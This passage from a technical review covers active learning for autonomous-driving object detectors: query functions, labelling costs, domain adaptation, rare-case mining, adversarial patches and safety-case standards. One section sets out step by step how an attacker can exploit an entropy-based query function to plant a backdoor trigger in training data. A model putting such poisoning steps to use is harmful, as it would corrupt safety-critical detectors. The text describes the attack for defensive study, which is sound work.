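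Haussmann, Fenzi and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Active Learning for Object Detection*, describe a selection system built at NVIDIA that also measures disagreement within an ensemble, a group of detectors trained separately for the same task:

disagreement = *H*(average *p*) − average of *H*(*p*)

Suppose two detectors both give a box a probability of 0.5. The average is 0.5, with an entropy of 1, and each detector's own entropy is also 1, so the disagreement is zero. The object may be too blurred for anyone to identify. If one detector instead gives 0.9 and the other 0.1, the average is still 0.5, but each detector's own entropy is only 0.47, so the disagreement is 0.53. Here the detectors have learned different things from their training, and a label would help settle which is right.

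Both measures score each image separately, so on video they may choose a run of nearly identical frames. Diversity methods avoid this by comparing examples with one another. The best known, core-set selection, represents each example *x* as a list of numbers *f*(*x*) taken from inside the network, and computes

score(*x*) = smallest distance from *f*(*x*) to *f*(*z*), over all labelled examples *z*

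The method picks the highest-scoring example, treats it as labelled, and repeats. Haussmann and colleagues multiplied the distance by the uncertainty score to select for both. When they chose 10,000 images in a single round, the best combination of this kind scored 71.3, compared with 70.4 for uncertainty alone and 69.7 for random selection.

The most direct approach is to estimate how much a batch of images would raise accuracy. Liang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Performance-Guided Reinforced Active Learning for Object Detection*, train a second network to propose batches, and reward it with

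gain = mAP after training on the batch − recent average mAP

The batch has no labels yet, so they estimate the first term with a detector that can also learn from unlabelled images. Training one for every proposal would take too long, with 2,200 proposals per round on the Pascal VOC photographs. Instead, they train 200 detectors on random batches in advance and estimate the value of each new proposal from the most similar of those batches. This cut the time for ten proposals from 4,800 minutes to 3.

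All these methods use the detector itself to find its weaknesses. *Generative Verification* (Zhang and Gong, 2026) uses a separate model instead. This model receives only the pixels inside a predicted box and predicts the label ten times, with different random noise each time. The method moves a box to the front of the queue if the detector was confident but the second model gave a different label all ten times. This catches confident mistakes that entropy misses and that a human operator had to find in the 2010 system. But the method can't find objects the detector misses completely, because there is no box to check.

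### From boxes to a score for the image

People usually label whole images, so the software has to combine the uncertainty scores of many boxes into one. For example, one image might contain a single doubtful pedestrian (*p* = 0.5, entropy 1) and another 12 cars that the detector is almost sure of (*p* = 0.98, entropy 0.14 each). Taking the highest score ranks the pedestrian image first, by 1 to 0.14, while adding the scores ranks the car image first, by 1.7 to 1, although there is little to learn from it.

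Whether averaging the scores removes the bias toward crowded scenes depends on what the average covers. The NVIDIA detectors give a probability at every position of a fixed grid, so an average over the grid is the sum divided by a constant, and it favours crowded scenes as the sum does. If the highest score is used instead, one outlier can determine whether the image is selected.

Haussmann and colleagues counted the boxes to be labelled under each selection rule. They began with 100,000 random images and added 200,000 from an internal collection of 847,000. Accuracy here is mAP averaged over several object sizes.

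| Rule | Boxes (millions) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.70 | 73.4 |
| Disagreement, highest score | 4.77 | 75.3 |
| Entropy, highest score | 5.30 | 75.2 |
| Entropy, average over the grid | 6.82 | 73.5 |
| Entropy of the final boxes, summed | 7.11 | 75.7 |

The summed rule scored highest but needed 92% more boxes than random selection. Disagreement scored only 0.4 points lower and needed 29% more boxes than random selection. Averaged entropy needed 84% more and gained almost nothing.

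Since the rules chose equal numbers of images, some of their advantage over random selection comes from extra labels, but probably not most of it. In a separate experiment by the same team, adding two-thirds more random images raised accuracy by only 0.8 points, while disagreement gained 1.9 points with 29% more boxes. This comparison is rough because random selection scored quite differently in the two experiments.

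Liang and colleagues saw the same bias on everyday photographs. Selecting by summed entropy yielded images with many objects of a few kinds, while selecting by averaged entropy tended to yield blurred or badly exposed images.

### NVIDIA's comparison with random and manual selection

Haussmann and colleagues then ran three rounds of active learning, using disagreement to select 200,000 images in each. The lead over random selection was 3.2 points after the first round, 2.0 after the second and 0.3 after the third. Some of this narrowing was inevitable, because by the third round both methods had taken 700,000 of the 847,000 images and their training sets largely overlapped. Active learning led by 4.2 points on bicycles after two rounds, but it never did better than random selection on cars.

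A variant that could choose the same hard image again scored 73.2 after three rounds with 402,000 different images, while training on the whole collection scored 69.0. Repeating hard images may explain the higher score, so a fairer test of the large apparent saving in labels would have been a comparison with a detector trained on all the labels with the hard images repeated.

The team then tried the system on a practical problem, detecting pedestrians and bicycles at night. Their existing detector's training data included few such scenes. From 2 million unlabelled night images, an ensemble of eight detectors chose 19,000, and human experts separately chose another 19,000. The researchers held back a tenth of each set for testing and repeated the split three times. The table shows how many points each selection added to the existing detector's score.

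| Test images | Class | Manual selection | Active learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| From both sets | Bicycle | 1.36 | 5.94 |
| From both sets | Person | 0.74 | 3.28 |
| From the manual set only | Bicycle | 2.28 | 3.18 |
| From the manual set only | Person | 1.28 | 1.35 |

The main result, that active learning gained about four times as much as manual selection, comes from the combined test. Half of the images in that test came from the active-learning set, so they resemble the training images of the detector trained on that set. On the experts' images, the advantage disappears for people and shrinks to 0.9 points for bicycles. However, this test favours the experts for the same reason, so active learning did well to match them. Both sets took about the same time to label.

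The experts tended to pick long runs of similar frames from one video, which probably hurt their results. The night test had no random baseline, so it shows that software can replace experts at this task, but not that either is better than random selection.

### Results since late 2025

Current work has moved towards detectors that draw three-dimensional boxes from a single camera, for which labels are expensive. In *IDEAL-M3D*, Meier, Günther and colleagues (2025) ask people to label individual objects rather than whole images. They choose these objects with a form of core-set selection that compares them using the inner layers of three different detectors and a general-purpose image model.

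On KITTI, the method started with 10% of the labels and stopped at 60%. In the official test on cars, the detector then scored 27.1 on easy cases, 18.9 on moderate ones and 16.7 on hard ones. The same design trained on every label scored 26.1, 19.2 and 16.9. With 40% fewer labels, the detector therefore did better on easy cases and fell short by about 0.3 points or less on the others.

That comparison doesn't show how much the selection contributed, because a random 60% might also come close. Meier and colleagues compare methods with a separate measure, accuracy averaged over the labelling budget. On KITTI, their method averaged 16.2 and random selection of objects averaged 13.5.

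In the same test, an uncertainty rule that chose the objects with the lowest confidence averaged 8.9, far below random selection. Distant cars are the hardest to place in depth from one image, so the rule chose them over nearby cars. When the same rule chose whole images, it averaged 14.2, above the 13.0 for random images, because people then labelled the nearby cars as well. The same query function can therefore beat random selection or lose to it, depending on whether people label whole images or single objects.

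*Learnability-Driven Submodular Optimization for Active Roadside 3D Detection*, from January 2026, reports a related problem with roadside cameras. Some distant or half-hidden vehicles are so ambiguous in a single image that people can't label them reliably. In a small study, detectors trained on such images did worse on vehicles and pedestrians than detectors trained on clearer ones. The paper's method, LH3D, therefore does nearly the opposite of entropy selection. It first keeps the images where the detector is confident about depth, then balances the classes, and finally looks for unusual arrangements of objects.

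LH3D started from 500 images, with a limit of 32,000 labeled objects in total. It reached about 80% of fully supervised accuracy. The gap to full supervision is much larger than in the KITTI result, but LH3D also used a smaller share of the labels.

The next table compares the new methods with random selection. The figures are comparable only within a row. The IDEAL-M3D figures are averages over the budget, and the others are final scores.

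| Method | Dataset and detector | Budget | Random | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDEAL-M3D | KITTI, MonoLSS | 60% of objects | 13.5 | 16.2 |
| IDEAL-M3D | Waymo, MonoCon | 25% of objects | 8.2 | 9.0 |
| LH3D | DAIR-V2X-I, BEVHeight | 32,000 objects | 34.4 | 38.3 |
| LH3D | DAIR-V2X-I, BEVSpread | 32,000 objects | 33.7 | 35.7 |
| LH3D | DAIR-V2X-I, BEVDet | 32,000 objects | 31.4 | 32.8 |
| Generative verification | COCO, SSD | 7,000 images | 30.3 | 31.5 |

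The new method wins in every comparison, by 0.8 to 3.9 points. LH3D's lead falls by almost two-thirds when only the detector changes.

Liang and colleagues tested their reward-based method on Pascal VOC and COCO. They report that it performed best throughout on VOC, and that on COCO it started slightly behind one other method and finished ahead. They show the comparison in a graph without giving the numbers, and neither dataset consists of road scenes.

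In these tests, which each method's developers ran themselves, older methods often did worse than random selection. With BEVHeight on the DAIR-V2X-I roadside data, five of the seven methods compared with LH3D scored below random selection at moderate difficulty, and core-set was 4 points below it. On Rope3D, another roadside dataset, all the competing methods in the comparison beat random selection. A published query function therefore may not help on new data.

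### How solid is the lead over random selection?

Sceptics argue that these leads may reflect how researchers run the tests. *Parting with Illusions about Deep Active Learning* (2019), by Mittal and colleagues, called for tests on more datasets and with both small and large label budgets. *ALBench* (2022) found that studies of object detection used such different set-ups that their results can't be compared objectively.

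Zhang and Gong took many of their rivals' scores from earlier papers but ran random selection themselves, which can make comparisons misleading. On COCO, entropy and random selection improved the detector by nearly the same amount, 2.2 and 2.3 points. Their final scores, 29.9 for entropy and 30.3 for random selection, make entropy look worse than it was, because its runs started from a weaker detector, scoring 27.70 rather than 27.97. Zhang and Gong also found that a single method's score differed by about 0.4 points on average from one paper to another. Judged against that variation, their own method was ahead of the strongest recent rival on VOC in the first two rounds, by 1.9 and 0.9 points, and level with it once there were 8,000 labelled images.

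The measured gains could also be partly due to chance, because random selection chooses different images each time. Its COCO scores had a standard deviation of about 0.5 points over three runs. Zhang and Gong's lead of 1.3 points is more than twice that, which is reasonable but not overwhelming evidence from so few runs. Meier and colleagues also averaged three runs, but all three began from the same detector, so their results don't include variation from the choice of starting images.

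The choice of test images also affects how selection methods rank. Kassem Sbeyti, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *Streamlining the Development of Active Learning Methods in Real-World Object Detection*, ranked five methods on the validation images of BDD100K and again on CODA, a collection of unusual road scenes. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.6, where −1 means exactly reversed. Some methods differed by less than 0.2 points, so part of the change in ranking is noise. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues warn that a lead of 1 point, typical of published comparisons, may not mean much.

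Their own results are also the best evidence against the sceptics. They started from a detector already trained on COCO, which should have made careful selection less necessary, and ran four repeats on KITTI and BDD100K. Selecting images by plain entropy still beat random selection by up to 7 points, and it also beat more elaborate measures of uncertainty. Giving rare classes more weight and correcting the detector's confidence scores added another 1.5 to 2 points. Training on 45% of the labels came close to the accuracy of training on all of them. The choice of starting images mattered little, since detectors that began up to 7 points apart soon reached similar accuracy.

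This shows that selection can help a pretrained detector. It doesn't show how much larger the gain would have been without pretraining, which would require running the same selection with and without it. It also doesn't show how the gain would change with stronger training methods, such as also learning from the unlabelled images. A random baseline that used the whole pool this way would be much harder to beat, and none of the comparisons in the table above includes one.

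Another reply is that research datasets understate the benefit of active learning. Their creators have already removed dull and duplicate images, so a random sample is fairly good. *ALBench* suggests that gains could be larger on raw recordings, which are noisier and more repetitive. This is plausible, but the NVIDIA night test, which used raw recordings, can't confirm it because it had no random baseline.

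Active learning probably still beats random selection, usually by a few points at most, if the query function suits the detector and the data. Checking whether it does requires training a random baseline on the same data, which adds to the cost.

### What selection costs

Each round of training takes longer as the labelled set grows. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues measured this on BDD100K with one graphics processor. Training took 25 hours for the starting set, then 29, 44, 54, 164, 233 and 282 hours for the six rounds. The six rounds total 806 hours, or about 34 days, and cost about $2,000 at their price of $2.48 an hour.

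Researchers developing a new query function pay this many times over. Four repeats of one method cost about $8,000, and comparing ten methods would cost $80,000. To reduce this, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues propose a measure called object-based set similarity, which judges a selection without training a detector. It works as follows:

1. Cut out every labelled object in the selected images and in the validation images.
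2. Record the proportions, colour and texture of each cut-out.
3. For each class, measure how far the two sets differ in these features, and combine the result with the number of objects in each set.

A selection that more closely resembles the validation set should produce a better detector, so a researcher can drop the methods whose selections resemble it least. Calculating the resemblance took 12 minutes on BDD100K with an ordinary processor. On KITTI, the paper reports an average correlation of 0.97 between this measure and the mAP that detectors later achieved, although its breakdown gives 0.74 for the first round and 0.83 for the third. For detectors trained on KITTI and tested on CODA, the average was only 0.27. The measure also needs labels for the selected images, so it saves computing but not labelling.

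A developer who uses one established method has a different budget:

total cost = boxes × cost per box + processor hours × cost per hour

BDD100K has about 70,000 training images with about 18 labelled objects each. At 10 seconds per object, the rate in Sivaraman and Trivedi's study, and an assumed wage of $15 an hour, an image takes 3 minutes and costs $0.75 to label. We assume the last round brings the labelled share to 45%, or 31,500 images. Random selection needs only the final training run of 282 hours, while active learning also needs the 549 hours before it. The last column of the table shows how much of the collection could be labelled using random selection for the same total cost as active learning.

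| Plan | Labelling | Computing | Random selection could label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | $23,600 | $700 | 45% |
| Active, one detector | $23,600 | $2,100 | 48% |
| Active, one detector, 29% more boxes | $30,500 | $2,100 | 61% |
| Active, six detectors, 29% more boxes | $30,500 | $8,900 | 74% |

The 29% is the extra labelling that NVIDIA's disagreement rule required, and six is the size of the ensemble in that experiment. The table excludes the time needed to score the unlabelled images and the longer final training run for a larger random set.

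At these prices, computing is a small part of the cost for a single detector, and the preference for crowded images costs about five times as much as the extra training. A comparison that gives both methods the same number of images would leave out these costs. A developer should instead compare 45% chosen by the software with 61% chosen at random, or with 74% if the software uses an ensemble. Entropy from a single detector seems the better place to start, since it did so well in the tests by Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues.

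Active learning saves less money when labels are cheaper. If the detector draws the boxes and people only correct them, at the 2.5 seconds per example that Sivaraman and Trivedi measured, the extra training for one detector costs as much as labelling 10% of the collection, up from less than 3%. Three-dimensional boxes take longer to draw, so careful selection is more worthwhile for them. On KITTI, IDEAL-M3D needed 33.7 hours of training in total, compared with 18.2 for simpler core-set selection, and at the same hourly price the extra 15.5 hours cost less than $40.

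## Does choosing better training data protect against changed conditions and attacks?

Most of those comparisons tested a detector on the same kind of driving that its training images came from. A developer who wants robustness needs images that come from a new place, show something rare or, for attacks, don't exist yet. The evidence is much better for changed conditions than for attacks.

### A few labels from a new place

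When a detector moves to a new country or sensor, the developer can label a small part of the new data and let a query function choose that part. Researchers call this active domain adaptation. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Bi3D*, applied it to LiDAR detectors in four steps:

1. Train a detector on the old dataset.
2. Train a small second network to tell old frames from new ones, and train the detector further on the old frames that look most like new ones.
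3. Group the new frames by similarity and take the most typical frame from each group, which avoids choosing runs of near-identical frames.
4. Have people label those frames, then train the detector on them together with the chosen old ones.

The table gives average precision for cars on KITTI, for detectors first trained on nuScenes or Waymo. "Sizes corrected" means the researchers resized the cars in the nuScenes or Waymo data to match the average in Germany, where KITTI was recorded. All the 1% and 5% rows include this correction.

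| KITTI frames labelled | Detector from nuScenes | Detector from Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2 | 22.0 |
| None, sizes corrected | 49.5 | 63.6 |
| 1%, random | 75.1 | 75.9 |
| 1%, chosen by Bi3D | 77.6 | 78.0 |
| 5%, chosen by Bi3D | 81.0 | 81.3 |
| All | 82.5 | 82.5 |

Labelling 1% of the frames recovered most of the lost accuracy, but the choice of frames made little difference. Randomly chosen frames gave 91% of Bi3D's improvement over the size-corrected detectors for the nuScenes detector and 85% for the Waymo detector. CLUE and TQS, two existing query functions designed for camera images, scored between 64.4 and 75.4 with the same number of labels, mostly worse than random selection. That comparison is rough because the random runs used the rest of Bi3D's training procedure.

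Yuan and colleagues also report that a detector trained using Bi3D with 5% of the labels beat one trained on all of them, but only in the bird's-eye view (89.6 to 89.0). The Bi3D detector had also been trained on a second dataset.

Adapting to a sparser sensor was harder. A detector trained on Waymo data scored 21.5 on nuScenes, whose single LiDAR records far fewer points. Labelling 1% of the nuScenes frames raised the score to 30.8, about halfway to the 38.6 reached with full labelling. Raising the share to 5% added little more than a point.

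Adapting a detector to a new dataset also makes it worse on the original one. After Bi3D adapted the nuScenes detector to KITTI, its score on nuScenes fell from 32.4 to 22.9. An adaptation method that used no new labels lowered the score to 19.9. A company that adapts its detector to a second city therefore has to keep testing it in the first.

Labelling randomly chosen images has worked well with cameras too. In *Simple Supervision Is Hard to Beat*, Zhang, Xu and Agrawal (2026) took four methods that adapt a detector to new images by training it on its own predictions. Adding human labels for a random 1% to 10% of the new images raised average precision by 1.7 to 18.3 points. They also tested ten elaborate ways of using the same labels, such as adjusting which of its own predictions the detector should trust, but none was consistently better than simply training on the labels. They did not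 compare random images with chosen ones, so a good query function might still do better.

The mix of training data can also matter. In *ReaLiTy and LADS* (2026), a LiDAR detector trained on data that was half clear-weather scenes did worse in snow than one trained only on real snow recordings. The paper's explanation is that the clear scenes diluted what the detector learned about snow. Artificial images can help when real ones are scarce. *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2025) used software to turn daytime photographs into night ones, which helped a daytime detector at night, but the benefit shrank as real night images became available.

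### The arithmetic of rare cases

Random selection works well after a move to a new country because every frame there shows the new roads, cars and sensor. It fails when only a few frames show what the detector needs. Suppose one frame in 100,000 contains a certain rare case, such as an overturned trailer. Then

expected number of rare frames = frames examined ÷ 100,000

Suppose a rare case appears in about ten frames of a pool of a million. A random choice of 10,000 frames would include 0.1 of them on average, with about a 90% chance of including none. A perfect query function would find all ten, a hundred times the random average. It can only select frames already in the pool, so any further examples would have to come from more driving or be created artificially.

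Even ten frames may show only one trailer, since at ten frames a second they could all come from one second of driving past it.

### Rare vehicles in the Waymo data

In *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (2022), Jiang, Najibi and three colleagues, all at Waymo, tested data selection on rare objects. They labelled 10% of the Waymo Open Dataset in full and treated the rest as an unlabelled pool. Each method could choose 1,268 vehicles, about 3% of those in the pool. People then labelled each chosen vehicle in every frame where it appeared.

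Their query function scores how unusual an object is. Like core-set selection, it describes each object by a list of numbers *x* from inside the detector, and a separate model learns how common each kind of list is:

rareness = −log *p*(*x*)

If the model gives an ordinary saloon a density of 0.1 and a flatbed trailer 0.0001, their scores (using natural logarithms) are 2.3 and 9.2. The highest scores in the dataset went to oversized trucks, trailers and a motorcycle underneath a trailer, but also to some boxes that people had drawn wrongly.

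The researchers used vehicles longer than 7 metres as a stand-in for rare ones. Random selection chose about 33 of them (2.6% of 1,268), and the rareness score chose about 388 (30.6%). The detector's average precision on large vehicles was 35.5 after random selection and 48.3 after selection by rareness. This lead of almost 13 points is far bigger than Bi3D's lead over random frames, which is consistent with random selection rarely picking a large vehicle.

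Choosing training data from the detector's mistakes did not help. The researchers gave one method the true labels and let it pick vehicles that the detector had got wrong or was unsure about. The score on large vehicles was 34.1, slightly below that of random selection. Many of the vehicles it picked were far away or half-hidden, with too few LiDAR points for any detector to recognise. In Sivaraman and Trivedi's work, choosing mistakes had been the best method. One possible reason for the difference is that a human operator marks only the missed vehicles that a person can see.

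Jiang and colleagues separate rare objects from hard ones, because more examples help with an unfamiliar shape but not with a car that is almost invisible. They measured disagreement among five detectors, then discarded any object more than 50 metres away or with fewer than about 200 LiDAR points. This filter raised the share of large vehicles among the chosen objects from 13.7% to 24.6%.

The best results also used a powerful offline model to label the vehicles that people had not, so part of the improvement comes from these automatic labels. With them, the score on large vehicles reached 57.1. Doubling the number of chosen vehicles raised it to about 61, similar to the 60.2 of a detector trained on every human label.

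Large vehicles are only mildly rare, at roughly 4% of the total. The dataset has 1,150 scenes of 20 seconds each, recorded at ten frames a second according to *VLMine* (2024), which makes about 230,000 frames. A case that occurs in one frame in 100,000 would appear in two or three of them, so the experiment can't show whether the method finds anything that rare. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the size of existing datasets as a limitation.

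More recent methods look for rare objects with vision-language models, which connect pictures with words. These models are trained on huge collections of pictures beyond the detector's own training data, so they may recognise an object that the detector has never seen. *VLMine* describes camera images in keywords and looks for unusual keywords. *Concept-based Explainable Data Mining with VLM for 3D Detection* (2025) selects scenes that contain named rare objects, and reports substantial gains over random sampling on rare categories with 20% of the training data.

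A developer can also build that outside knowledge into the detector instead of using it to choose data. *FOMO-3D* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach because construction workers and other important road users appear too rarely in ordinary driving, and it reports large gains on rare classes.

### From a dataset to a fleet

A vehicle company can enlarge the pool itself. If a thousand cars each drive eight hours a day and record ten frames a second, they record 288 million frames a day. A case that occurs in one frame in 100,000 would appear in about 2,880 of them. If each encounter lasts two seconds, that is 144 encounters a day, compared with at most one in a typical research dataset.

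The cars can hardly transmit all that video, so they need an onboard rule for which moments to save. A query function can't later select a frame that the car has deleted. A rule that saves frames when the detector is unsure would lose every object that the detector confidently misses. Saving the moments when the driver brakes but the detector reports no object, or when camera and LiDAR disagree, would catch some of those objects.

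Research by company staff gives only indirect evidence of how fleets choose data. The Waymo study used a public dataset of preselected scenes, and NVIDIA's night-time test began with 2 million stored images. Both describe how to choose from stored footage, but they don't show which frames a fleet saves or whether either company uses the tested method in its normal operations.

### Attacks have to be generated

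Selecting training images from recorded driving can't do much against adversarial patches. The attack studies report no malicious use of patches on a public road, and if the recordings contain no patches, no query function can select them. Training on old patches would also give only partial protection, because an attacker can optimise a new patch against the retrained detector.

Developers therefore have to make the attacks and add them to the training data, as in adversarial training. *REAP* (2022) tested this on more than 14,000 road signs from real driving scenes, using software to fit patches to each sign's angle and lighting. Clearly visible patches fooled ordinary detectors on fewer than 28% of the signs, and adversarially trained detectors on only 1%. Adversarial training also lowered mean average precision on clean images by about 5 points. *IPG* (2025) also adds generated patches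 to a detector's training images, then attacks the retrained detector with new patches. This is the fairer test because a real attacker could do the same.

Neither study used active learning, and it's not obvious how much labelling work it could save here. If software pastes a patch onto an already labelled pedestrian, nobody has to draw a new box. The main burden is the computing needed to optimise the patches. A query function could still choose which unlabelled street scenes to label and then attack.

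### Active learning with adversarial training

No study appears to have tested whether choosing better training data protects object detectors against changed conditions and attacks. PBCAT comes closest, but it selects which parts of an image to alter, not which images to label. The direct evidence comes from image classifiers, mostly from one study.

*Robust Active Learning* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2021) compared 11 ways of choosing training images, including random selection, on four collections of small pictures such as handwritten digits and house numbers. The study trained 15,105 networks. The attack added faint noise to the whole picture, and on colour pictures it could change each pixel by about 3% of the brightness range.

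Active learning alone did not protect the networks against attacks. On CIFAR-10, a collection of pictures of everyday objects and animals, they classified up to 94.8% of ordinary pictures correctly but at most 0.20% of attacked ones.

Guo and colleagues then replaced each chosen picture with an attacked version during training. This made every network more robust, but random selection gave more robustness than any of the ten query functions in all 180 statistical comparisons, which covered six combinations of data and network and three kinds of attack. Entropy was among the worst query functions for robustness. Several others still beat random selection on ordinary accuracy.

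The researchers attribute this to query functions choosing unrepresentative pictures. Entropy-based selection picks the pictures for which the network's predictions are least certain, but an attacker can start from any picture, including the clear, typical ones that this method leaves out. The researchers found that the more a batch's entropy differed from that of the whole pool, the less robust the network became, with a correlation that reached −0.84 at one stage of training. They then designed a query function that picks pictures of low, medium and high uncertainty in the same proportions as the pool. It beat random selection on robustness by up to 3.84%.

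*Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026), which compared 15 selection rules, suggests something similar for changed conditions. The best rule for retraining classifiers chose examples covering a wide range of the network's internal activity. It did better than rules designed specifically to choose retraining data. That study didn't test detectors either.

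The same may not hold for detectors. A street scene contains many objects, so a query function that selects scenes with uncertain objects also brings in many ordinary cars and pedestrians. Also, the attack added noise to the whole image, whereas a patch makes large changes to a small area. A useful experiment would adversarially train two detectors in the same way, one on random street scenes and the other on scenes chosen by a query function, with the same number of boxes in each set, and then optimise new patches against each detector.

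People may still need to check generated attacks if the changes are strong. In *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness* (2019), one annotator checked 730 heavily altered pictures, and the researchers could add only the 448 that still showed the original object to the training data.

### Confident errors

Entropy has a weakness against hiding attacks. If a patch lowers the detector's confidence in a pedestrian from 0.95 to 0.05, the entropy stays at 0.29, because both values are equally far from 0.5. A weaker patch that lowers the confidence only to 0.5 raises the entropy to 1. A query function that uses entropy would therefore select images with partly effective patches for people to label and miss those with the most effective patches.

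Even without an attacker, a detector that has learned to treat an unfamiliar object as background may give it no box to score. The rareness score of Jiang and colleagues has the same gap because it covers only objects that the detector has reported.

Nakamura, Ishii and Yamashita (2024), in *Active Domain Adaptation with False Negative Prediction for Object Detection*, choose images from the new domain by estimating how likely the detector is to have missed objects in them. According to the abstract, the results are close to those of full labelling, for a fraction of the work. *Active Learning for Deep Object Detection* (2018) describes an easier case, in which the detector is fairly sure that an object is present but unsure of its class. Software can save such objects as "unknown" and pass them to people.

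Using part of the labelling budget for random frames also helps to catch confident misses, as long as they are common. A thousand random frames will contain about ten if the detector makes such an error in one frame in 100, but probably none if it does so in one frame in 100,000.

### Planted training data

An attacker who knows the query function can use it to get harmful images into the training set. Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, tested this on image classifiers. The aim is to plant a backdoor, which makes the model give a chosen answer whenever a certain faint pattern, the trigger, is present. The attack works as follows:

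1. The attacker takes new images of one class, starting with those that the current model finds most doubtful.
2. Software makes many slightly blurred, noisy or brightened copies, adds the trigger to each, and keeps the copy with the highest entropy.
3. The attacker puts these images into the unlabelled pool, and the query function selects them because of their high entropy.
4. People give them the correct label, because the trigger is too faint to notice.
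5. The retrained model learns to associate the trigger with that class, and later gives the same answer for other images that contain it.

The attacker altered 0.5% or 1% of the pool, and people labelled 10% of it. In a pool of 10,000 images, for example, the attacker might alter 100 and people would label 1,000. Random selection would pick about 10 of the altered images. If a query function picked all 100, they would make up a tenth of the newly labelled data. The backdoor worked in up to 94% of cases, and Zhi and colleagues report a 43% improvement over the same attack with random selection.

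These attackers had full access to the model and could edit images before they entered the pool, which would be difficult to do against a vehicle company. A real attacker might instead place an object beside a road for passing cars to film, but the trigger would then have to survive changes of distance and light. The experiments used only small digital pictures, so they did not test this.

*Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019) describes a defence against an earlier attack of this kind. At each step the software picks at random among several selection rules, such as highest entropy, most unusual example and pure chance, so an attacker cannot be sure that a high-entropy image will reach the training set. The defence would also reduce the damage from confident errors, because some examples are chosen for labelling regardless of how unsure the detector is about them.

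## How is a safety argument for a detector put together?

Accuracy in snow and attack success rates describe a detector, but they don't show that a car using it is safe enough for the road. To argue that, developers write a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It has four kinds of parts:

- A claim is a statement that could be true or false, such as "the car stops for stationary vehicles".
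- An argument gives the reasons why several smaller claims together establish a larger one.
- Evidence, such as a test result, directly supports the smallest claims.
- An assumption is something the argument relies on without proving it, such as that the brakes work.

Car engineers define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, so even the top claim allows for some crashes. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) separates the risk argument, which explains how the developer reduces each hazard, from confidence arguments, which give reasons to believe the risk argument. For example, a test in which the detector found 96% of pedestrians is part of the risk argument, while the reasons for trusting that test, such as who ran it and on what images, are part of a confidence argument.

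### From a stopped car to a limit on missed frames

A worked case in *The missing link* by Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), from the University of Waterloo and the car-parts maker DENSO, provides numbers for an example. A car drives at up to 40 km/h (11.1 metres per second) in a small city, in clear summer daylight. Its LiDAR detector processes ten frames a second. The car brakes comfortably at 2.01 m/s² and at most at 2.86 m/s², and it aims to stop 4 metres short of an obstacle. Adding the reaction time of 0.3 seconds that Kaul and colleagues assume, the argument runs as follows:

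1. The car avoids collisions within its operational design domain, the conditions in which it is meant to work.
2. It must therefore stop for a stationary car ahead.
3. To stop comfortably, it must detect that car at a distance of at least speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate) + gap, which is 3.3 + 30.7 + 4 = 38 metres.
4. With the hardest braking and no gap, it needs 3.3 + 21.6 = 24.9 metres. If it detects the car any later, it will hit it.
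5. The car covers 1.11 metres per frame, so it takes just under 12 frames to travel the 13.1 metres between those two points. From 38 metres onwards, the detector may therefore miss the stopped car in at most 11 consecutive frames.

If the tracker needs four detections in a row before it reports an object, as in the simulations by Schreier and colleagues, the limit falls to eight. The limit rises to 23 if the car can brake at 7.3 m/s², so the argument also needs evidence about tyres and wet roads. Speed matters even more. At 80 km/h, a car must detect an object more than 130 metres away to brake comfortably, but the KITTI-trained detector in the tests by Wang, Chen and colleagues did badly at 50 to 70 metres. A low speed limit in the operational design domain therefore makes the detector's task much easier.

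Salay and colleagues calculate a different limit, for a stopped car that the system is already tracking and braking for. In the worst case, the automated vehicle stops braking 19.65 metres from the stopped car and accelerates instead. After 0.48 seconds, or five frames, it can no longer avoid a crash. The tracker drops an object only after nine consecutive misses, so the detector has to miss the stopped car in at least 14 frames to cause the crash.

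### What the standards cover

No single standard covers this whole argument. The table lists five standards, with the subject of each and an example of a problem it would address.

| Standard | Subject | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in electrical and electronic systems | The detector's processor freezes |
| ISO 21448 | Limits of the intended function, and foreseeable misuse | Everything works as designed, but the detector misses a lorry in low sun |
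| ISO/PAS 8800:2024 | AI in road vehicles, from data to monitoring in use | The training images include too few lorries |
| UL 4600 | Criteria for judging a safety case | The argument assumes dry roads without a reason |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Security of vehicle electronics | An intruder alters the detector's software |

ISO 26262, the oldest part of this framework for cars, covers hazards caused by faults, but most of the detector failures in the preceding sections involve no fault. They fall under ISO 21448, which covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) explains that the standard divides driving scenarios into four areas, by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers test the known hazardous scenarios and change the system where it fails. They also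 search for unknown hazardous scenarios, such as an overturned trailer that nobody thought to include in the tests.

ISO/PAS 8800 applies the same thinking to AI. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) reports that the standard includes checking the quality and coverage of training and test data. UL 4600 sets out how to assess a finished safety case, but *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) notes that it gives no process for building one. The paper also reports that international rules require a safety argument before an automated vehicle can receive type approval, the official permission to put a vehicle model on the road.

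### Attacks between safety and security

Defending against a printed patch can fall outside the work of both the safety team and the security team. ISO 21448 covers foreseeable misuse but excludes deliberate attacks, as Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) note in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. Security engineers working to ISO/SAE 21434 identify threats to a vehicle's electronic systems and choose protections. But a patch on the back of a lorry involves no break-in, since an undamaged camera records a real scene and unaltered software processes it. Tesla told Feldman and colleagues that such attacks were outside its bug bounty programme, which shows how nobody can end up responsible for them.

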